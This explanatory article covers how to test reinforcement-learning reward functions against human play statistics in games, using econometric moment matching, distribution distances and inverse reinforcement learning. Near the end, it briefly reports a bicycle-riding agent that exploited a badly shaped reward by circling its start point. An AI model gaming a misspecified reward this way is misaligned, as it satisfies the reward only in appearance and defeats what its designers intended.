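# Using aggregate human play data to validate reward functions in games

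## What a reward function claims and what records of play can test

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome of play, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to accumulate as much of this reward as it can. Games suit this kind of training because they have clear rules and take little computing power to run. They also attract enormous numbers of human players, who leave records of their play.

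Investigators can use records of play to check a reward function against human behaviour in two ways. They can train an agent on the reward and compare its play with statistics from many players, or they can work out how good people's choices are under the reward. Game studios are interested in these checks because they want automated playtesters that get stuck where customers will. Cognitive scientists hope to learn something about what people want. How much either check establishes depends on what the reward function is supposed to get right and how much of each session the game kept.

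### States, actions, policies and rewards

*Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021) describes games using the standard formalism, a Markov decision process. At each time step, the game is in some state and the player takes an action. The game's mechanics then determine the probability of each possible next state, and the transition yields a reward, which may be zero or negative. In a match-three puzzle, for instance, the state is the arrangement of the pieces and the number of moves left, and an action is a swap of two neighbouring pieces. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

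A policy is the rule by which a player or agent picks actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The action value Q(s, a) also matters for judging human choices. It is the return a player can expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines all of these terms.

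Human play shows players' policies but not their rewards, if they have any in this sense. The nearest thing to a visible reward is the game score, and the scoring function serves as the reward function in Roohi and colleagues' formal account. But a developer can instead train an agent to finish a level in few moves and ignore the points, and many human players ignore the points too. Some games have no score at all. When there is a score, Roohi and colleagues note that some kinds of challenge may affect it more than others. For example, a hard decision is more likely to affect the score than an emotionally demanding scene.

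### Designed, learned and intrinsic rewards

A designed reward is one that somebody wrote by hand. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, describe an example called CARMI, which they ran in a turn-based tactical game inspired by Ubisoft's *Mario + Rabbids*. The agent receives a target for each of several end-of-episode counts, such as shots fired and heals used, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the targets. The formula treats every count as equally important, which is a judgement. They give the example of a self-driving car with nine measures of speed and one of safety, which could earn a good reward by attending to speed alone.

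A learned reward comes from data. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked with *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four in which each player starts on a small island and leaves it by one of three jumppads. They compared recordings of an agent in pairs and trained a neural network to give the preferred recording in each pair a higher reward. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one recording over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their rewards. About 100 comparisons were enough for over 90% accuracy on recordings that the network had not seen. However, the preferences came from a programmed rule that ranked recordings where the agent reached a chosen jumppad first, those where it reached either of the others second, and those where it reached none last. Human players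 use all three jumppads, so this reward deliberately steered the agent away from the human pattern even though it was learned from data. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi survey, instead infers the reward from observed behaviour, though many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, not on the game's score. For example, an agent in a dungeon game might receive a reward of 1/√n on its nth visit to a room. It gets 1 for the first visit and 1/2 for the fourth, so it has a continuing reason to explore. Empowerment, another intrinsic reward, is larger when the agent has more influence over what happens next or more options to choose from.

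### What games record

The most detailed kind of record is a full replay, from which anyone can reconstruct the state and action at every step. In chess, the list of moves is enough to determine every position. The chess server Lichess publishes its rated games with every move and both players' ratings, and games since April 2017 also include clock times. Lichess marks accounts that belong to programs, whose games researchers will want to exclude from statistics on human play.

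Three-dimensional games are harder because an action log lists what the player pressed, and the screen recording often paired with it shows only part of the underlying state. *AceAction-5M* (2026) and *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) both describe datasets of this kind. Part of the *AceAction-5M* data comes from full-time in-house staff who held a Gold rank in the game, so its thousands of hours are not a representative sample of players.

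Some recordings do not include the player's actions. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) is a collection of recordings of the dungeon game NetHack. According to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), the collection includes action labels for games played by a program called AutoAscend but not for those played by humans. *NitroGen* (2026) addresses the same problem in internet videos by reconstructing the player's inputs from the footage. These inputs are estimates, and their errors carry over into any later comparison of choices.

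Other records contain only end-of-episode metrics, a handful of numbers per episode. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues represent the reduction from full records to metrics as a summarising function ψ, which takes a whole trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions) and returns M numbers. In their tactical game, a single state is a list of 7,414 numbers and an agent has 1,258 distinct actions, but the agents in their experiment trained on just seven metrics per episode. The metrics don't show whether a player healed before or after a fight.

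One reason to keep so little data is that full trajectories take more storage than metrics. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues, two of whom worked at Ubisoft, add that bandwidth is limited when data come from remote machines and that regulations can forbid collecting such detailed data. They also say that playtests during production usually yield small amounts of aggregated data. Their account comes from inside one company, not from an industry survey, but the reasons are general.

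Further averaging produces figures for a whole level. Roohi and colleagues use the pass rate (the probability that players complete a level) and the churn rate (the share who quit the game or leave it for a long time after trying that level). *Estimating Player Completion Rate in Mobile Puzzle Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli, 2023) uses the completion rate of levels in *Lily's Garden*. Per-episode metrics still show whether the players who shoot most also heal least, but averaging over a level removes that information too.

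The corpora differ in size by many orders of magnitude:

| Source | Game | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | Chess | 7.95 billion standard rated games, January 2013 to June 2026 | Every move, with ratings |
| *Dungeons and Data* (2022) | NetHack | About 1.5 million games by just under 50,000 people | Screen recordings, no actions |
| *NitroGen* | Over 1,000 games | 40,000 hours | Video, reconstructed inputs |
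| Jelley and colleagues | *Bleeding Edge* | 9,875 hours from 8,788 matches | Screen images, controller actions |
| *AceAction-5M* | Several 3D games | About 5,180 hours | Screen recordings, keyboard and mouse actions |
| *GameHorizon Suite* | 21 games | 5,000 hours | Video, actions, written instructions |
| Roohi and colleagues | *Angry Birds Dream Blast* | 95,266 players, 168 levels | Pass and churn rates |
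| Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues | Tactical game | 25 players, 10 levels each | End-of-episode metrics |

Even a large dataset of human play can mislead. *Dungeons and Data* reports that the median game in the human NetHack recordings never gets past Beginner status, yet most of the recorded steps come from long games with medium to high scores. An average therefore describes beginners if it is taken over games and fairly good players if it is taken over steps.

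### Two meanings of "moment"

In econometrics, a moment is a number such as a mean or variance of the data, as in the "method of moments" for fitting models. To players and designers, a moment is a point in the game, such as when a bridge collapses. "The agent matches the human moments" could mean that it completes levels as often as people do, or that it turns left where they turn left. Here, an aggregate statistic (or just a statistic) is a number computed over many episodes or players, and a situation is a particular point in play where one can compare human and agent choices.

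### Three claims about a reward function

Someone who says that a reward function "fits human play" may be making any of three claims.

The behaviour claim is that an agent trained on the reward plays as people do. It can be tested by running the agent and comparing its statistics with those of human players. The result depends on the training method and the amount of training as well as on the reward. The claim also needs to specify whether the agent should match the human statistics themselves or only how they vary between levels. The agent that Kristensen and colleagues trained could not reach human-level performance across all levels of *Lily's Garden*, but the differences in its behaviour between levels correlated strongly with the differences in people's behaviour.

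The choice claim is that the choices people made score well under the reward. To test it, the investigator takes situations from the human record and compares the action value of what the person did with those of the alternatives. The agent never has to play a whole game on its own.

The motive claim is that the reward is what people are pursuing. This is a claim about the players' aims.

A reward function can satisfy either the behaviour claim or the choice claim without satisfying the other. Consider a reward function that gives zero for everything, which Arora and Doshi mention as an extreme case of a reward that can explain any observations. Every action is then equally good, so no human choice can score badly, but an agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer any action and will not play like a person. For the reverse case, suppose a reward function in *Bleeding Edge* draws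 one of the three jumppads at random before each match, with odds equal to the human proportions, and rewards only the use of that pad. If the agent sees the result of the draw and is well trained, it would reproduce the human proportions almost exactly. But players may pick their jumppad according to where the opposing team is, and those choices would earn the reward only by coincidence.

Cognitive scientists have faced a similar problem. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, recommend judging a model both on how well it predicts observed data and on whether it generates the behaviour of interest. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show that a model can do well on the first test and fail the second. In one of their tasks, a participant chooses repeatedly between two options,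 one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 trials. A model that repeats the previous choice predicts most of an adaptive participant's choices correctly, because people mostly repeat their choices. But when the model generates its own sequence of choices, it tends to stay on the old option after the swap.

Namazova and colleagues then tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human data from 160 experiments. In this task, it predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the Llama model it was built on did, but it showed a weaker reversal when it generated its own choices, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, with data from 31 people, Centaur predicted about as well as a specialised model but did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. These are laboratory tasks and the models are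 not reward functions, but the same mechanism applies to games. Each prediction starts from a situation that a person reached, whereas an agent playing alone has to continue from situations its own earlier mistakes produced.

The motive claim goes further than the other two, and it is harder to pin down because neither of them follows from it without further assumptions. A beginner at chess may want only to win, but her moves score badly under a reward for winning, and an agent trained on that reward will soon play nothing like her. Inferring players' choices from their motives requires assuming that they are skilled enough to act on their aims, and inferring the agent's behaviour requires assuming that it shares their limitations. We also can't infer motives from choices and behaviour alone. A player who follows a trail of coins may want the coins or the exit they lead to, and as long as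 the trail follows the route to the exit, a reward for either will pass both of the other tests.

Bad play makes this worse because the same record supports two readings. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues point out that standard methods treat a poor demonstration as a failed attempt to maximise one shared reward, while their own method treats it as a successful attempt to maximise a different one. Players also may not share a single reward, so a model fitted to all of them at once may produce an average style that no actual player has.

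The data a studio kept determines which claims it can test. It can test the behaviour claim with pass rates and end-of-episode metrics. Testing the choice claim requires records of situations and actions, so the studio needs replays or good action logs. Testing the motive claim also requires evidence or assumptions from outside the record. Many uses need only the behaviour claim. Namazova and colleagues compare simulated participants to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulated participant can be useful even if it explains nothing about the people it imitates. Similarly, a designer can use a prediction of which level will drive players away without an explanation of why they leave.

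## Simulating a reward function and comparing it with human statistics

An investigator can test the behaviour claim in six steps:

1. Choose a candidate reward function.
2. Obtain the policy it implies, by training an agent or, in a very small game, by calculation.
3. Run the policy for many episodes.
4. Apply the summarising function ψ to each episode and average the results, exactly as the game did for its human players.
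5. Measure the distance between the agent's statistics and the human ones.
6. Compare this distance with what chance alone would produce.

Obtaining the policy usually takes the most computing, because each new candidate reward function needs its own policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes how to reduce this computing in economic models by training one neural network that takes the model's parameters as extra inputs. A game-playing agent could similarly receive the reward's weights along with the state, so that the investigator can try new weights without retraining.

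### A level with two routes

Level A is an invented level with two routes to the exit. On the safe route, a player finishes with probability 0.9 and collects 2 coins. On the risky route, a player finishes with probability 0.6 and collects 8 coins. Players keep their coins even if they fail. Suppose 1,000 players make ten runs each and take the safe route 70% of the time. Their completion rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, and they collect an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 coins per run.

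A policy on this level is just a probability of taking the safe route, so we can work out what each reward implies without training anything:

| Player or agent | Safe route | Completion rate | Mean coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 70% | 0.81 | 3.8 |
| Agent that maximises coins | 0% | 0.60 | 8 |
| Agent that maximises completion | 100% | 0.90 | 2 |
| Completion reward with logit choice, β = 2.82 | 70% | 0.81 | 3.8 |

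Neither maximising agent comes close, because an agent that always picks the better route never mixes them. The last row uses logit choice, a rule under which better actions are more likely but not certain. With two options, the probability of taking the safe route is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the action value of the safe route minus that of the risky one. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow value: at β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the better option. Under a reward of 1 for completion, d is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and solving for a probability of 0.7 gives β = ln(0.7/0.3)/0.3 ≈ 2.82.

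This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because we chose β to produce the 70% and both statistics follow from that share. A different reward with its own β could match them equally well. The test does rule out a reward for coins alone, which cannot reach 70% under logit choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random and takes the safe route half the time, and raising β makes it take that route less often.

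If the 10,000 human runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.004 for the completion rate and 0.027 for mean coins. Both maximising agents in the table differ from the human figures by more than 20 standard errors on both measures. Runs by the same player are probably similar, which makes the real standard errors larger, but even if each player stuck to one route throughout, the gaps would be at least 15 standard errors.

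Simulation adds its own noise. According to Scheidegger, with S simulated datasets, each as large as the human one, the variance of the gap is 1 + 1/S times its value without simulation noise. A single simulated dataset therefore doubles the variance, while ten add only 10%. He also recommends using the same random draws for every candidate, so that a change in the distance reflects the change in the parameters rather than luck. In a game, this would mean running every agent on the same randomly generated levels. Because training is also random, two agents trained on the same reward can end up with different policies, so it is worth training several.

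### Combining several statistics

With two or more statistics, the investigator has to decide how much each gap matters. Econometricians have a standard way to do this, the simulated method of moments, which Dovonon and Hall (2015), in *GMM and Indirect Inference*, trace to work by McFadden in 1989 and by Duffie and Singleton in 1993. Let g be the list of gaps, with each entry the simulated statistic minus the human one. The method chooses the parameters that minimise

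D = g′Wg,

where W is a table of weights called the weighting matrix and g′ is g written as a row. For two statistics this is w₁₁g₁² + 2w₁₂g₁g₂ + w₂₂g₂². The same number can rank candidate rewards that nobody has fitted.

The choice of W can reverse the ranking. Suppose a clumsy agent on level A takes the safe route 70% of the time, as people do, but falls more often and completes 75% of its runs. A bold agent survives each route as often as people do but takes the safe route only 65% of the time, so it completes 79.5% of its runs and collects 4.1 coins.

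If W gives every statistic a weight of 1, D is 0.004 for the clumsy agent and 0.09 for the bold one. The clumsy agent seems much closer to the human players only because coin counts are larger numbers than completion rates. Scheidegger's second option is to divide each squared gap by the variance of that statistic, which removes the effect of units. D is then about 234 for the clumsy agent and 134 for the bold one, so the bold agent is now closer.

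The "optimal" W, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the gaps, also accounts for how the statistics vary together. On level A, runs with more coins fail more often, so the bold agent's lower completion rate is what we would expect given its extra coins. The optimal W avoids counting the same difference twice, and the bold agent's D falls to 119. The clumsy agent has no extra coins to account for its failures, and its D rises to 267.

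"Optimal" here means that the fitted parameters are as precise as possible in large samples if the model is correct. According to *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025), researchers sometimes avoid the optimal matrix because estimating it from a small sample with many statistics can bias both the estimates and their standard errors. Many choose weights by hand to suit their goals. Scheidegger adds that when the model is wrong, the optimal matrix can give larger errors than equal weights. This matters for games because a simple reward function is unlikely to describe players exactly. A studio that mainly wants to predict completion rates has good reason to weight them heavily and to report that choice.

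### Testing with surplus statistics

An investigator who fits as many parameters as there are statistics can often match all of them, whether or not the reward is right. The investigator can test the reward when there are more statistics than parameters. Dovonon and Hall explain that fitting k parameters to q statistics sets k combinations of the gaps between the simulated and human statistics to zero. If the model is correct, the other q − k combinations should also be close to zero, even though the fitting did not force them to be.

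The usual test statistic is J = T g′Wg at the best-fitting parameters, where T is the number of human observations and W is the optimal matrix, scaled to match. If the model is correct, J follows a chi-squared distribution with q − k degrees of freedom in large samples. In smaller samples, its cut-offs can be misleading. In simulations from *Limited-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2026), a cut-off from bootstrapping (resampling the data many times and recalculating J) was reliable even at modest sample sizes.

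On level A, the completion reward has one fitted parameter, β, and there are two statistics, which leaves one surplus statistic to test the model. Suppose people had collected 3.8 coins per run but completed only 0.78 of their runs. J would be roughly 60, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so the test would reject the model. The error would be in the assumption about how often people survive each route, not in the reward. In the model, an agent's completion rate is 1 minus a twentieth of its mean coins, whatever mix of routes it takes, so an agent that averages 3.8 coins always has a completion rate of 0.81. No reward that only affects the choice of route could therefore match both human statistics.

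J therefore tests the whole model, including its assumptions about skill, not just the reward. Scheidegger lists three explanations for a large J: the model is wrong, the statistics were badly chosen, or the investigator underestimated the sampling noise.

Researchers can also leave a statistic out of the fit and use it only as a check, which makes it a held-out statistic. *Standard Errors for Calibrated Parameters* (2021) treats this as the special case in which the weight matrix W gives some statistics zero weight, and derives tests that still apply to them.

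### Comparing whole distributions

Averages can match even when the underlying behaviour is very different. The figures for level A would be the same if every player took the safe route in seven runs out of ten or if 700 players always took it and 300 never did. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to compare distributions, here how the share of safe runs varies across players.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to each outcome. It first averages them into a mixture M, then measures how far each is from M:

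JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if it were a pile of earth. Work here is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the earth mover's distance can rank agents differently. People on level A collect 2 coins in 70% of runs and 8 in the rest. If one agent collects 3 coins in that 70% of runs and another collects 7, and both collect 8 in the rest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human play is 0.7 for both agents, because it ignores how far apart different outcomes are. The earth mover's distance is 0.7 coins for the first agent and 3.5 for the second. The earth mover's distance is better when outcomes have a natural distance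 between them, as coin counts and map positions do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is better for outcomes without a natural distance, such as which weapon a player picks, because it doesn't need one.

*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) uses the earth mover's distance to compare where players and bots spent their time over 1,430 rounds of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. By this measure, the learned movement model was 1.8 times as similar to human play as a rule-based bot and 1.9 times as similar as a third bot. The paper also counts teamwork behaviours such as flanking, since a map of positions does not show whether teammates moved together. However, the learned model did not turn corners as sharply as people do.

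*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) compares an agent's positions over 100 minutes with those in two sets of human recordings. When the agent was trained on one set, its map coverage was closest to that of the players in that set. After fine-tuning on the other set, it was closest to those players instead. Even within one game, how closely the agent matched human play depended on which players it was compared with.

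*COMBAT* (2026), a paper on a model that generates fighting-game rounds, uses the distance to compare the damage done in each frame. It also compares average health over a round, which can match even if individual rounds unfold quite differently. The agents in these three works imitate recordings, so the results test imitation rather than a reward function, but the measures would work equally well for an agent trained on a reward.

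In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) tested an agent trained to play a maze game with a stated reward of +1 for each token it collected and −1 for falling off the map or being attacked. They cut each episode into short stretches of movement and shifted each stretch to start at the same point, so that only the shape of the movement mattered. They then compared samples of human and agent movements using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical.

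To compare the distance with sampling noise, they repeated the comparison after pooling the human and agent movements and drawing both samples from the pool. If humans and the agent move alike, pooling should not change the distances. Their p-value is the share of pooled distances that exceed a low quantile of the unpooled ones. With the 10% quantile, the p-value should be about 90% for identical behaviour and fall towards zero as behaviours diverge. It also depends on the quantile and the sample size, so it is more useful for ranking agents than as an absolute score.

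For stretches of four steps, the trained agent scored 74% against the two human players combined, while the two humans scored 70% against each other. A scripted agent that followed a navigation map scored 0%. This is a good result for a very simple reward, but it rests on only two people and 40 mazes, and the players' combined data may be easier to resemble than either player's alone. The trained agent also needed 288 steps per maze segment, compared with 190 and 222 for the humans, so short stretches of movement can look human even when the agent progresses much more slowly.

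Colbert and Saeedi also applied their test to recordings from an earlier study in which 60 people judged two agents' navigation. The judges had found one agent more human-like 78% of the time, and the test ranked the agents in the same order, at about 20% and 9%. Random halves of the human data scored about 90% against each other, much higher than the score between the two individuals in the maze game. It is easier for an agent to match the similarity between two individuals than the similarity between two random samples of a group, so a claim that an agent is "as close as humans are to each other" needs to specify which comparison was used.

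### Inferring a reward from summaries alone

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) infer which rewards could have produced the summaries, rather than starting with a candidate reward and checking it, as the investigator has done so far. In their example, Alice can take several routes to work through different scenery, and the question is whether the duration of her commute alone can tell us anything about the scenery she prefers. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods cannot answer this because they need to know the route. Their method needs only a known summarising function, a way to simulate the environment, and a policy for each candidate reward.

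Their exact method calculates the likelihood of the reward parameters θ, which is the probability of the observed summaries y₁, …, y_N if θ were correct:

L(θ) = ∏ᵢ Σ_τ P(yᵢ|τ) P(τ|θ).

For each summary, the first method sums over every possible trajectory τ, multiplying the probability that an optimal agent would follow τ by the probability that τ would produce that summary. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so this works only for tiny problems. The second method replaces the full sum with an average over simulated trajectories, but it has problems when none of them could have produced the observed summary.

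Their third method, approximate Bayesian computation, avoids calculating the likelihood. It simulates summaries for a given θ, measures their distance from the real ones, and rates θ as more plausible the more often that distance falls below a threshold. On level A, we could try many values of β and keep those that bring mean coins within 0.1 of 3.8 and completion within 0.01 of 0.81. Apart from simulation noise, the values we kept would run from about 2.6 to 3.1. This range shows how precisely the summaries determine β, which a single best estimate would not show. *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate a behavioural parameter from a playable version of Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation.

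Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested their three methods, one exact and two approximate, on simulated agents whose rewards they knew. Each agent moved from the edge of a grid to a goal at the centre, and different kinds of terrain carried different penalties. The methods received only the starting square and the number of steps. On grids of 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 squares, both approximate methods recovered the penalties about as accurately as the exact one, and all three did better than random guesses. The approximate methods also worked on larger grids, where the exact one was too slow. In one typical case with two kinds of terrain, the data determined the ratio of the penalties but left their overall size uncertain. In another, neither penalty could be determined well.

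These agents behaved optimally for a reward of the assumed form, but human players may not. On level A, an optimal agent would mix the two routes only if they had exactly the same value. However, the approximate methods can estimate any parameter of the simulation, so an investigator could add a choice rule such as logit and estimate β along with the reward.

The researchers tested the method on human data from a study of people searching drop-down menus, not from a game. The model agent lost reward for every millisecond it took. They fitted the length of each glance, the time needed to select an item, and the probability of remembering the layout, using only the mean and spread of people's search times. The fitted model took 980 milliseconds when the target was present and 430 when it was absent, close to the human averages of 970 and 470.

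The model roughly matched people's search times but did worse on eye movements, which were not used to fit it. It made 3.1 eye movements per search when the target was present, compared with 2.2 for people, and 1.4 compared with 1.9 when the target was absent. The fitted parameters also reflect people's speed and memory more than their goals, because the model assumed from the start that people wanted to finish quickly.

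### Expert games as structural estimation

Board games leave a complete record of moves, so researchers can fit a model to individual choices instead of summaries. Igami (2017) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* that the developers of two famous game-playing programs did this with methods economists already knew. Structural estimation means fitting a model of how people make decisions, with parameters that describe things like preferences.

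Bonanza is a program that plays shogi, or Japanese chess. Its evaluation function scores how promising each position is, and its developer, Kunihito Hoki, fitted the function's 50 million parameters to about 50,000 professional games. For each setting of the parameters, the program searched several moves ahead for the best move, and an outer procedure adjusted the parameters to make these moves match the professionals' moves. Igami compares this to John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust also solved the decision problem for each candidate set of parameters and kept the set that best explained Zurcher's choices.

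AlphaGo's developers first trained a neural network to predict human moves in Go, using 160,000 games by strong players. It predicted 55.7% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 27% for a much simpler model. They then improved the network by having it play against versions of itself, and used the resulting games to train a second network that estimates the chance of winning from any position. Igami matches these stages to a two-step method in economics, which first estimates how people choose in each state and then simulates those choices to find each state's value.

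However, neither program estimates a reward. In Igami's account of the games, the reward is fixed at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Hoki estimated a value function, which describes how good a position is for someone who wants to win. With unlimited computing power, the value of every position could be calculated from the rules and the reward, so there would be nothing to estimate. Bonanza's weights describe professionals' judgement about how to win, not a taste for certain arrangements of pieces, and we can't infer from them whether professionals care about anything besides winning.

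The link to human play is also weaker for AlphaGo's value network than for its first network. Igami writes that the simulated games came from the improved policy, so the value network estimates that policy's chance of winning, not a human player's. Hoki, too, wanted strength more than realism. He tried adding games by amateurs, which a model of amateur play would need, but dropped them after finding that they made Bonanza play worse.

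### Other causes of a mismatch

When an agent's statistics differ from the human ones, the reward may be wrong, but there are several other possible explanations.

The agent may be poorly trained. To check, researchers can calculate how much reward the human players would have earned. People on level A earn 0.81 per run under the completion reward. If an agent trained on that reward earns only 0.75, a better policy exists that the agent has not learned, so its statistics are weak evidence about the reward. This check matters for Kristensen and colleagues' agent, which fell short of human performance on some levels of *Lily's Garden*. An agent that passes may still be undertrained, because the best policy may be far better than human play.

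The agent may also know more than players do. Colbert and Saeedi's scripted agent knew where every token was and went straight to the nearest one. It hit far fewer walls than the human players did, though they were trying to collect the same tokens. On level A, a trained agent has learned from thousands of attempts that the risky route fails 40% of the time. A new player who thinks that route is easy may take it even if she cares only about finishing.

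Faster reactions can reverse the agent's choices. Suppose the risky route is hard only because its platforms collapse quickly, and an agent that reacts instantly finishes it 95% of the time. If we train this agent to maximise completion, it will take the risky route every time and collect 8 coins. Its coin count would suggest that we rewarded it for collecting coins, although we rewarded it only for finishing, and its fast reactions made the risky route the more reliable way to finish.

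Players and agents may also have different interfaces. Colbert and Saeedi gave both the same set of movements, but the people saw the maze in first person and the trained agent received distance readings from sensors. In other games, an agent might set an exact aiming angle directly, while a person has to reach it with a thumbstick.

Igami lists further features of human play in expert board games that the models behind Bonanza and AlphaGo leave out. Players have limited time and make more mistakes when it runs short, and opponents try to cause those mistakes. Players seriously consider only a few of the legal moves. They also differ in style and strength, and their knowledge of good play changes over the years.

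An investigator can separate these explanations by keeping the reward fixed and changing one of the agent's advantages at a time, such as by delaying its reactions or hiding information that players don't have. If the statistics then move towards the human values, the advantage caused at least part of the original mismatch. But adjusting the delay until the statistics match adds another fitted parameter. It is better to measure people's reaction times separately and give the agent that delay before looking at the results.

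## Why a good match does not single out one reward

An agent's statistics can match the human ones as closely as chance allows even if players don't share the agent's reward. Inferring the reward takes two steps, from the statistics to a policy and from the policy to a reward. Many policies can share the same statistics, and many rewards can produce the same policy. Econometricians call this a problem of identification, meaning that even unlimited data might not single out one answer. Data from more players reduces sampling noise, but it can't distinguish between rewards that would produce the same data.

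### From statistics to a policy

Besides differences between players, the averages on level A hide how a player's choice of route depends on the previous run. Suppose cautious players always take the safe route after a failure and take it 63% of the time after a success. Stubborn players always take the risky route after a failure and take the safe one 86% of the time after a success. If both groups take the safe route on 70% of first runs, they keep taking it at that rate. Each group completes 81% of its runs and averages 3.8 coins. Telling the groups apart requires the order of the runs, which the averages leave out.

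Arora and Doshi describe rewards that are weighted sums of features of play. The expected return under such a reward is the same weighted sum of the features' average totals, so an agent that matches people's average completion and coins earns the same average return as they do under any weighted sum of those two quantities. If a finish is worth 1 and a coin is worth w, both earn an average of 0.81 + 3.8w per run. This holds for every w, so we can't infer from equal earnings which w players have, or whether they care about either quantity.

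An investigator with full replays can estimate the policy directly by counting how often players take each action in each state. The investigator must still infer the reward from the policy, and no summary can make this step easier. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards lead to the same policy, anything calculated from that policy is also the same for both.

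### From a policy to a reward

The simplest case is the all-zero reward, which fits any policy, as Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another example, a reward that is positive for the action the player takes in each state and zero for any other. This reward fits the player's choices perfectly, but only because it is defined from them.

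Less artificial examples come from shaping, which means adding bonuses to a reward so that agents learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential is zero once the episode is over. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to

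(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Nothing the player does can change the starting state, so nothing she does can change the total.

The same cancellation works from any state onwards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof in terms of action values. He takes the equation that defines the best action values under the old reward and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. The result is the equation for the new reward, so

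Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

When all actions in a state lose the same amount of value, the best action stays the best, and logit choice gives the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between action values.

Suppose the safe route on level A has a checkpoint that everyone who takes the route reaches, and give the checkpoint a potential of 0.5 with no discounting. Players receive 0.5 for reaching the checkpoint and lose 0.5 when they leave it, whether they then finish or fail. The new reward produces exactly the same play as the old one, even though it seems to reward caution. If the designer forgets the deduction, the safe route is worth 0.5 more, and players with β = 2.82 would take it 91% of the time instead of 70%. Klassen quotes a real case of this mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise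 it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues also show that any change other than shaping or a positive linear transformation may alter the best policy, unless we assume more about the environment. In any particular game, more changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe one that is important for claims about motives. A reward can depend on how an action turns out, but choices depend only on its average over the possible outcomes. On level A, we could give a reward of 1 for finishing, or we could give 0.9 for choosing the safe route and 0.6 for choosing the risky one, whatever happens afterwards. The averages are the same, so the choices are too. But a player with the first reward wants to finish, while a player with the second prefers the safe route and doesn't mind failing.

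How many rewards fit the data also depends on how players choose. If they always take the best action, we learn which action is best in each state but not by how much, and many changes to the reward leave the best action the same. If they follow logit choice with a known β, the choice probabilities also reveal how much better one action is than another. According to Skalse and colleagues, the only reward changes that leave those probabilities the same are shaping and changes that preserve each action's average reward.

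Even that leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the action. Cao and colleagues point out that with n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. A game with 1,000 states and four actions leaves 1,000 of the reward's 4,000 numbers free. Their first theorem shows how to construct every reward that fits. Choose any value v(s) for each state and set

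f(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. This reward produces the policy π, whatever values we chose. The theorem uses a version of logit choice in which players also value keeping their later choices varied.

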